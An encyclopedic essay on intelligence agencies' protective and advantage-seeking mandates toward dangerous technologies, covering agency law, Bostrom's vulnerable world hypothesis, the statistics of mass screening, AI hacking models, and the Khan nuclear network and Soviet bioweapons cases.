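# Intelligence agencies and the control of dangerous technologies

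## What intelligence agencies do and what a dual mandate is

An intelligence agency is a state body that secretly gathers and analyses information and, in some cases, carries out covert operations abroad. Most large states have several. Governments set them up to learn what rival states and armed groups can do and intend to do, and to stop those rivals from learning the same about their own state. Dangerous technology has been part of the work since at least the 1940s, when the pressing question was who was building an atomic bomb. Today the work also covers biological weapons, hacking of the computers that run power stations, and the capabilities of new AI models. Governments want their agencies to warn and protect them, and also to help them get ahead of other states, sometimes with the same technology they fear.

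### The work and the agencies

Intelligence agencies are best known for collecting information. Officers recruit informants (human intelligence), intercept communications or enter computer systems (signals intelligence), photograph territory from satellites, and read a great deal of published material. Analysts then interpret what has been collected and write reports for presidents, ministers and generals, ideally including their doubts and competing interpretations. Counterintelligence officers defend against foreign spies and saboteurs by finding them, then blocking them, misleading them or making use of them.

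In covert action, a government tries to change conditions abroad while hiding its role. Secretly paying a foreign newspaper to run certain stories is covert action, whereas bugging the newspaper's office is collection, because the aim is to learn something. Agencies also give security advice, which is their least secret activity. They use what they have learned about attackers to tell government departments, companies and sometimes the general public how to protect buildings, data and networks.

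Seven bodies come up repeatedly in the history of this subject:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and carries out most American covert action.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US defence department, intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's own military and classified networks.
- The Director of National Intelligence is an official, not an agency. The director heads the whole group of US agencies and advises the president on intelligence.
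- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a police force that also does counterintelligence inside the United States.
- The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's counterpart to the NSA.
- MI5, formally the Security Service, protects the United Kingdom, "primarily" from "terrorism and threats posed by states", as the agency puts it in MI5's *About Us*.
- The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency. It spies abroad and handles counterintelligence and political security at home, work that the United States splits between the CIA and the FBI.

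### How the law assigns the work

American agencies take their functions from statutes and presidential orders. The *National Security Act of 1947*, much amended since, defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorism. It also lists the members of the intelligence community, currently eighteen, from the CIA to an office in the Treasury.

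*Executive Order 12333*, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and George W. Bush substantially rewrote in 2008, divides the work among US intelligence agencies. It bars the CIA from performing internal security functions inside the United States. It assigns covert action to the CIA unless the president decides that another agency would do better (the armed forces have an exception in wartime), and no agency may use covert action to influence American politics or media. The NSA runs signals intelligence, and its director is also "National Manager for National Security Systems", the post responsible for the defensive half of the agency's work. Those systems are the government's own sensitive networks and don't include an ordinary citizen's laptop, so the NSA's defensive duty under this order is narrower than a duty to protect the public.

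Both kinds of duty appear at the start of the order. Agencies are to supply information for foreign, defence and economic policy, and for protecting national interests from foreign threats. The presidents asked for "special emphasis" on countering espionage, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which somewhat favours the protective duty. But they left the priorities to whoever is president, and wrote no rule for cases where protecting people and gaining an advantage over a rival require opposite decisions.

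British law is shorter and in one respect clearer. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions side by side. The first is to monitor, make use of or interfere with communications and equipment, and the second is to advise on cryptography and protecting information. GCHQ may carry out the first only for national security, for the UK's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad, or to prevent or detect serious crime. The Act does not limit the advice to these purposes, and a later amendment lets GCHQ advise any organisation and the general public. GCHQ gives much of this advice through the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of the agency that deals openly with industry.

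On paper, MI5 comes closer than any other agency on the list above to having a single mandate. Under the UK Parliament's *Security Service Act 1989*, its job is to protect national security, safeguard the economy against threats from abroad, and support the police against serious crime, all of which are forms of defence.

### Catastrophic misuse and dual-use technology

Catastrophic misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or the breakdown of systems that a society depends on. A group could steal highly enriched uranium and set off a crude bomb in a city, or release a contagious pathogen altered to get past existing vaccines. A cyberattack could cut off a whole region's electricity for weeks in winter. With AI, a person of modest skill might direct a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to find unknown flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and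 water companies and attack them all within hours.

The AI example is more realistic than it would have been two years ago. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The definition covers only deliberate use on a large scale. It excludes a laboratory leak, and an AI system that causes damage no one wanted, because neither is deliberate. It also excludes ordinary computer crime, such as locking up one hospital's records, because the scale is too small. Such an attack may well kill someone, and police and intelligence agencies both pursue the criminals responsible.

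Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb with more passes. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help programmers fix them or help attackers break in. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would speed up both attackers and defenders within months (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

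An agency or official with a dual mandate has both a protective task and an advantage task. The protective task is a duty to shield the public from a danger, such as a weapon, a plot or a flaw in widely used software. The advantage task is a duty to help the state gain an economic, military or diplomatic advantage over others. The term is easily confused with dual use, which is a property of a technology.

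Dual-use technology and a dual mandate can each occur without the other. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body, deals with dual-use software but has only a defensive job. The nerve agent VX has practically no peaceful use, yet an agency with a dual mandate could still face a conflict over it. For example, the agency might have an informant inside a foreign VX factory who also reports on that country's military plans. Exposing the factory would protect people, but the agency would probably lose its informant.

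### Three forms of dual mandate

The most familiar form of dual mandate combines attacking computer systems with defending them. The NSA has long presented the two as complementary. On a web page archived in 2004, it said that intelligence gives the country an information advantage over its adversaries, and that protecting information "prevents others from gaining advantage over the Nation". In a recruiting-style flyer, the NSA (2019) called itself the home of the country's "codemakers and codebreakers".

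That account is persuasive when the two sides use different equipment, because an agency can break the enemy's cipher machine and strengthen its own without either job interfering with the other. It is much less persuasive when everyone buys the same telephones and runs the same operating systems, because a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can exploit) then exists in both the adversary's ministry and the local hospital. If the agency reports the flaw, the manufacturer fixes it for both. If the agency keeps it secret for spying, both remain vulnerable, and another attacker may find it. Governments have had to create a procedure for such choices, called the equities process. Congress also requires annual reports on certain vulnerabilities that US agencies procure.

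A broader form of dual mandate combines protecting the public with advancing national interests, and it need not involve computers. After a visit to GCHQ, the British politician Michael Ellis listed its five missions as counter-terrorism, cyber security, serious and organised crime, support to defence, and "strategic advantage". The first four are mainly protective, while the fifth is about advancing national interests. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), President Donald Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that would enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance". The tension in this form is mostly over priorities, because an agency has only so many linguists and informants, and a secret it has used for one purpose may be worthless for the other.

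In the newest form of dual mandate, an agency examines a product and is also its customer. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which AI models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Two months later, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to all the models, "and we're going to take advantage of that", Defense One reported. The same article relayed an account by current and former officials that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and gauging how well the model could find weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

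The concern is about incentives, as nothing here shows that buying the product has biased the agency's judgement of it. A good examiner must be willing to call a model dangerous and annoy the company that made it, while a customer wants the strongest version soon and a good relationship with the supplier. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expressed the customer's side in May 2026, in remarks published in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He wanted the NSA to have "the most capable hacking tools" and said the government should cultivate its relationship with Anthropic, not damage it. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, a civilian ministry that buys no tools for espionage.

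The forms overlap, and by 2026 the NSA had all three. An individual can hold a dual mandate too. In October 2026 Trump appointed the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, to lead a federal AI task force together (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Whether this gives Clayton a new duty to protect the public depends on what the task force does.

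### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a program that helps drug makers design proteins. An analyst at an intelligence agency discovers that the program also makes it much easier to design a more dangerous version of a known virus. The company doesn't know this. The agency suspects that one of the company's customers, a laboratory, works for a hostile state's secret weapons programme.

The program is dual-use technology. Nobody has yet committed catastrophic misuse, which would take a deliberate release. The analyst has found only that such a release has become easier to prepare. Whether there is a dual mandate depends on who employs her. At a public health institute, her job would be done once she reported the problem, but at an agency with both tasks, she has to refer a decision to her superiors.

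An officer who thought only of protecting the public would want to warn the company, have it repair the program, and help it check who its customers are. One who thought only of gaining an advantage would see reasons to keep quiet. As long as the suspect laboratory trusts the program, the agency can try to watch what the laboratory does with it, and may learn more about the weapons programme than any informant could tell it. The agency might also pass the discovery to its own state's defence researchers, giving them a head start on vaccines. It could not lawfully build the virus as a weapon, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids member states to do so. But while the agency stays silent, the public is unknowingly exposed to the risk that another customer will stumble on what the analyst found.

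The two officers would both repair the program if the suspect laboratory were not a customer, because silence would then gain nothing. They would probably also agree if the virus spread easily from person to person, because an outbreak would reach the agency's own country whoever started it, and that harm would outweigh any intelligence about a rival. The advantage task gives the strongest reason for silence when the people at risk are not the agency's own, as is likely with an agent that does not spread, such as a toxin.

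Both tasks can also require silence. If a terrorist cell is using the program and police need ten days to find all its members, even the protective officer would hold back the warning for ten days. She would then ask the company to make the repair discreetly and avoid any public announcement, since that would teach other people what the program can do. An outsider who later learned that the agency knew and stayed silent could not tell from that alone which task had prevailed. They would also need to know how long the silence lasted, whom the agency told in private, and what it did with the program in the meantime, and agencies classify those facts.

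## The argument for an intelligence role against catastrophic misuse

The analyst in the invented case discovered the danger only because a state was paying her to look for such things in secret. The argument that a state should do this has four premises:

1. Some technologies, existing or still to come, may let a small group kill very many people.
2. Controls on materials, the threat of punishment and companies' own safeguards will not stop everyone who wants to try.
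3. Secret agencies can find the people who get through.
4. The lives saved outweigh the risk that the agencies, or whoever controls them later, will abuse their powers.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a strong reason to give intelligence agencies this protective task. The fullest defence of similar claims is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He writes about "preventive policing", a state's capacity to stop people before they act, rather than about spy agencies in particular, so applying his argument to them takes an extra step.

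### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept that secret for long. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the government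 had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities before the police had confiscated the glass.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like the present one, with three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so that a few, the "apocalyptic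 residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and watching individuals would help with them to very different degrees.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Where the harm comes from | What watching individuals could do |
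|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Destruction becomes so easy that a few people among billions are enough | A great deal |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Powerful states have an incentive to attack | Little, and it might do harm |
| 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many people each gain from a slightly damaging act | Usually unnecessary, as states can penalise polluters afterwards |
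| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Bad luck, though everyone acted in good faith | Practically nothing |

The argument for an intelligence role mostly concerns Bostrom's type 1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. In type 2a, the danger comes from states themselves, and Bostrom points out that governments with tight control over their own people have fought the bloodiest wars. Better surveillance might still help by making arms treaties easier to verify.

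### Whether a small group could kill millions

The danger a weapon poses depends less on how easy it is to make than on how much damage it does for the effort required. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape destruction. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years. Groups with such ambitions have existed, including al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

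Jason Matheny, a former senior intelligence official and president of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, also worries about biology. In his *Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he warned that new tools could let a state, a group or even one individual build viruses that could kill many millions of people.

None of this has happened, and a sceptic can fairly ask how anyone knows it could. Aum had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts with anthrax failed, and the nerve agent it released on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people, not thousands. The economist Bryan Caplan, who contributed to a book on global catastrophes, wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause. The scientist Michael Nielsen concedes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that nobody can test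 the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even inventing a black ball would not show that its discovery was nearly inevitable.

Nielsen nevertheless takes the danger seriously, because experience is a poor guide to what an undiscovered technology can do. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Magnesium burns in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, but the planet's inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and they would think a planet-wide one absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to start it.

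The first premise also claims much less than Bostrom's hypothesis does. A release that killed a hundred thousand people would make it true, though that is far less than 15 per cent of humanity. Even tiny probabilities can justify some effort. By Caplan's own arithmetic, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to each of seven billion people, at $10 million a life, has an expected cost of $70 billion. So the premise is hard to reject outright. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an attack is, and without one it is hard to say how much risk of abuse a state should accept to prevent it.

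### What other controls leave open

Bostrom considers the alternatives to surveillance and finds a weakness in each. Censorship only delays the danger, since someone else will rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works well for bombs that need enriched uranium but fails if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He suggests that persuading half of all would-be destroyers to change their minds would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because a single remaining one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Voluntary caution is similarly limited, because one careful developer achieves little if a careless one follows. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, for example, did not bind other developers.

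The most serious alternative to secret surveillance is checking who gets something an attacker needs. Someone engineering a virus often needs synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers by sending them the sequence they want. A supplier that screens its orders compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for it. It can then fill the order, ask questions, refuse, or tell the authorities. A false alarm leads to a few emails and perhaps a few days' delay. The supplier learns nothing about the customer's politics or friends, and it can do the screening openly.

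Bostrom favours such controls and would take them further. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a machine to make DNA at home. He would also consider licences for amateur biologists, background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of key equipment.

Input controls are incomplete, however. A buyer can split a sequence among several suppliers, or use a supplier in a country with laxer rules. Software that compares orders with known pathogens may not recognise a new one. Bostrom adds that existing rules focus on physical samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technique are increasingly the greater worry. He concludes that such measures protect against only some possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

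That is enough to support the second premise, but it doesn't show that a secret agency must cover the gaps. When a supplier refuses a suspicious order, somebody should find out what the customer does next, and an ordinary police force might do that as well as a spy service could. Better input controls also leave fewer such cases.

Defence is another alternative. In the debate over *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against Bostrom's conclusions, the essayist argued that cheap vaccines, masks or drugs could make mass surveillance unnecessary. A virus that costs its maker $5 per infection might do no harm if a vaccine costs $1 a dose. One critic answered that a black ball is by definition something that such defences don't stop. Another pointed out that a vaccine must be delivered as well as invented, and that defenders need doses everywhere while an attacker may need only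 one release. The second reply is much stronger, because the first is true only by definition and nobody can know in advance which pathogens will fit that definition.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes intervening even earlier. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery, when engineers build each technology from earlier ones in steps they can explain. Researchers could therefore map which lines of work lead towards danger, and governments could steer away from them before they need to watch anyone. Ćirković admits that critics may think the territory too large to map, and no such map exists yet.

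### Finding ten people in a million

Suppose 1,000,000 people have the skill to turn some technology into a weapon, and 10 of them are plotting to do it. An agency screens the purchases, travel and messages of all 1,000,000. Its program catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is probably far more accurate than any real program could be.

If a program screens a million people, 10 of whom are plotters, and is right about 99 per cent of the people in each group, it will flag 9.9 of the plotters on average. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Anyone it flags is therefore 99.9 per cent likely to be innocent, because innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one.

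Suppose the agency then runs a second program, equally accurate but using independent evidence, on the 10,010 people on the first list. It flags 99 per cent of the remaining plotters and 1 per cent of the innocent people, leaving about 110 names, 10 of them plotters. If checking each person took an investigator two weeks, the first list would take about 400 years of work and the second about four. But the second screen also raises the chance of missing at least one of the ten plotters from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, which matters a lot if one release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

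| Screening | People flagged | Plotters among them | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One screen | about 10,010 | about 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent screens | about 110 | about 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Two screens that share half their false alarms | about 5,010 | about 10 | 1 in 500 |

The last row is closer to real life. Two screens are independent only if an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. A vaccine researcher might order fragments of a dangerous virus, read about how it spreads, and visit foreign laboratories that work on it. Programs that screen purchases, reading habits and travel would all flag her for the same reason, which is her job. Agencies also tend to build their screens from the same databases, so one wrong entry, or two people with the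 same name, can produce several alarms.

The same problem occurs with the guilty, because a plotter working under cover of a respectable laboratory has an innocent explanation for every purchase and trip, and so may pass all the screens.

Experience with lie detectors supports this point. The US National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advised the federal government not to rely on polygraphs to find spies among its employees. In an appendix to the full report, the National Academies calculated that if at most one employee in 1,000 is a major security risk, the test would wrongly label at least hundreds of innocent people deceptive for each spy it caught, even on optimistic assumptions about the test. Spies who have learned to beat it make the trade-off worse. The plotters in the example above are a hundred times rarer than the security risks in this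 calculation.

A later report from the same institution reached a similar verdict on computer screening, calling automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to Tunkelang in *NRC Report*. Taipale (2007) disagreed with this line of criticism, telling the US Senate that many critics who cite false positives misunderstand data mining, and that the choice between security and privacy is a false one. A flag need not lead to an arrest, and may only help an analyst decide which file to open first. All of this evidence predates current AI, which could read the 10,010 files very quickly. But faster reading helps only if the files contain something that separates plotters from researchers. Matheny told Congress that synthetic biology and AI lack the usual intelligence signatures that distinguish benign from malicious use. As a remedy,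 he wanted hundreds of leading private-sector scientists and engineers to get security clearances and advise the government.

The better reply to the arithmetic is that agencies seldom have to start with a million strangers. An informant or a worried colleague may point to one laboratory with 200 staff, one of whom is a plotter. The same 99 per cent screen would then flag about three people, probably including the plotter. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper drew a similar lesson from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that the security agencies had lacked focus and the ability to combine information about specific suspects.

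So the third premise is plausible for agencies that follow leads but weak for agencies that screen a whole population. Estimating how often good leads arrive in time requires the historical record, much of which is secret. Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult to determine which government programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

### Lives saved against the risk of tyranny

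One way to improve those odds is to know far more about everyone. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately Orwellian "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. It passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police.

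Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of world output adjusted for purchasing power and slightly over at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. It would still raise false alarms, and one per wearer per year would mean about 21 million a day.

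Bostrom also thinks that a state may not be able to wait until the danger is obvious. A blogger might work out how to turn a newly published experiment into a means of mass killing, leaving the authorities days or hours to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. A state could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He gives no overall verdict on the Panopticon, though readers often take him to be recommending it. His summary for policymakers does say that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

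Caplan thinks efforts to prevent a catastrophe could do more harm than the catastrophe itself. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he put a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting for a thousand or more. In one of his "particularly scary" scenarios, exaggerated fears of doomsday become the justification for creating such a government. Past tyrannies were vulnerable because tyrants die. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that internal killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's.

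Technology might remove that weak point. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a dictator who leaves an AI system in control of the army and the surveillance network, with orders to pursue the same goals for ever. It gives a rough estimate of below 1 per cent for the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century. That figure and Caplan's cover different periods and rest largely on guesswork, so they don't really conflict.

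A less dramatic danger is that surveillance expands beyond its original purpose, which Martin calls "mission creep" in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. In the case he describes, the surveillance was necessary at first to stop rogue users of dangerous AI. He notes that the remedies for rogue users and for mission creep can conflict. The law article *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2026) argues that pervasive data collection greatly strengthens authoritarian governments, whatever its purpose.

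Ćirković adds that repression may create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how many real terrorists begin this way. But if the effect is at all common, harsher surveillance would create more plotters as well as catch more of them.

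In reply, Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies might have to give permission before the system could operate, and that officials would see only what they legitimately needed, with names and faces removed where possible. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of liberty. He finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems had so little outside oversight, because it means designers have hardly begun to look for better systems. Neither offers a detailed design, and how well existing safeguards restrain agencies is a separate question.

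Caplan and 80,000 Hours estimate the total risk of tyranny. Judging the fourth premise requires knowing how much a particular power adds to that risk and how many deaths it prevents, and nobody has measured either. Still, a warrant to read one suspect's messages adds almost nothing to the risk of lasting tyranny. A permanent record of what everybody does would add far more, because a future ruler could use it to find opponents before they had organised. Following leads also produces far fewer false alarms than searching everyone's data. The case for targeted intelligence work is therefore fairly strong, while the case for watching everyone depends on a black ball that may not exist.

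People also disagree about who should make that judgement. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study human extinction, calls on them to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make the judgement more democratic. An intelligence agency would find that difficult because much of its evidence is secret.

Even if all four premises are true, they justify only a narrow power. Bostrom says his argument supports the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and supports other powers only so far as they help with that. His reasoning gives an agency no reason to steal a rival's designs or to keep a dangerous but useful technology to itself.

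Szilard's own history shows how a warning about a dangerous technology can lead a government to develop it. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Franklin D. Roosevelt to the danger of a nuclear chain reaction, and the US government eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their part as protection against Nazi Germany getting the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Szilard could not persuade the government to demonstrate the weapon over an unpopulated area, and the United States dropped the first two bombs used in war on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

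## How agencies find and disrupt dangerous programmes

The argument for giving intelligence agencies a protective role depends on whether they can find dangerous programmes in time and act effectively against them. Their record is mixed. American and British agencies got inside A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, and a computer worm wrecked centrifuges in Iran. But Western agencies also badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, paid no attention to the sect Aum Shinrikyo before it attacked Tokyo, and described in detail Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

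### Warning, attribution, interdiction and sabotage

Warning means telling decision-makers about a danger early enough for them to act. Attribution means working out who is behind an attack or a programme. Interdiction means stopping materials, equipment or plans on their way to a buyer, and sabotage means damaging a programme so that it fails or slows down.

These tasks need different kinds of knowledge. A warning can be useful without names and dates, but customs officers who want to seize a shipment must quickly learn which ship and which container to search. The presidential commission that reviewed US weapons intelligence in 2005 found the agencies poorly equipped for this. It pointed out in *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* that a lengthy analysis could come too late to stop a ship carrying nuclear material.

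Attribution matters because a threat of retaliation deters only attackers who expect to be caught. The commission worried that a state could release a pathogen and pose as a terrorist group. Attribution can take years even when the attack is domestic. Someone mailed anthrax to American newsrooms and senators in 2001, killing five people, and the FBI closed the case only in 2010. It blamed an army scientist who had died before prosecutors could charge him.

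### Khan's nuclear supply network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copies of Urenco's designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. He then built Pakistan's enrichment programme by secretly buying parts abroad. From the late 1980s he used many of the same suppliers to sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

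Western governments knew that Khan was buying nuclear technology long before they understood that he was also selling it. President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan over the stolen designs in April 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the United States needed Pakistan's help. The CIA received reports in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Robert Einhorn, who worked on non-proliferation at the State Department, told the newspaper that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying. They also thought his dealings with Iran had fallen off, but he was Iran's main nuclear supplier for at least ten years.

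By 2000 the agencies knew much more about Khan. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later said they had been "inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms". In April 2000 British analysts believed that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. Two years later they knew that he ran the business from Dubai and made parts in Malaysia. They kept watching to learn who else was buying, until they judged in January 2003 that it would be dangerous to let him continue.

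In October 2003, US and Italian authorities diverted a German-registered ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that Libya had ordered a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. The seizure gave the United States and Britain evidence they could show to Libya and Pakistan without exposing some of their informants and intercepts. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

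Waiting to stop Khan's network had drawbacks. "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," Einhorn said. According to Libyan officials, Khan delivered plans for a nuclear warhead in late 2001 or early 2002, after the agencies had been watching his network for well over a year. Two specialists who examined the plans told the Los Angeles Times that they were an excellent starting point for anyone designing a bomb. The network also noticed the surveillance in the summer of 2002 and began shredding its papers, so investigators may never learn whether it had other customers.

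Those who favoured waiting reasonably wanted to dismantle the whole network, not just arrest Khan. Two other reasons had little to do with him: the NSA and the CIA wanted to protect their sources, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States again needed Pakistan as an ally. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much each reason counted, but the best chance to limit the damage probably came much earlier, in the years after 1989, when Iran was still learning to use what Khan sold it.

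The seizure changed less than its fame suggests. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s, and his son had approached British intelligence in March 2003, seven months before the ship reached Taranto. Much of Libya's equipment had barely been unpacked. US officials nevertheless believed that the seizure finally persuaded Gaddafi, and it certainly made it harder for him to withhold anything. Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought, and Iran has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, gives much of the credit for Khan's fall to international inspectors, who pressed Iran until it admitted having foreign suppliers.

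### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the work the treaty banned. Its main new organisation, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Christopher Davis, a former British defence intelligence specialist, wrote in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff at its height, and that the defence ministry's own laboratories probably employed another 15,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. By 1985 the Soviet Union had warheads of plague ready for its intercontinental missiles.

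Western governments had reasons to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. After the Western press reported the outbreak, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. In an *Intelligence Assessment* that the State Department has since published, American analysts concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site, though the State Department's own analysts dissented.

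The agencies had detected the programme but underestimated its scale. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) discussed it publicly. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected and told British officials what he knew. The Soviet effort turned out to be ten times larger than American or British agencies had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

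Part of the explanation is that few people were looking. After President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, Davis writes, Western governments closed intelligence desks and let their experts retire. Many officials thought that only nuclear weapons mattered, and in 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". A larger staff might have noticed how many microbiologists were disappearing into Biopreparat, but would still have struggled to prove what the scientists did there.

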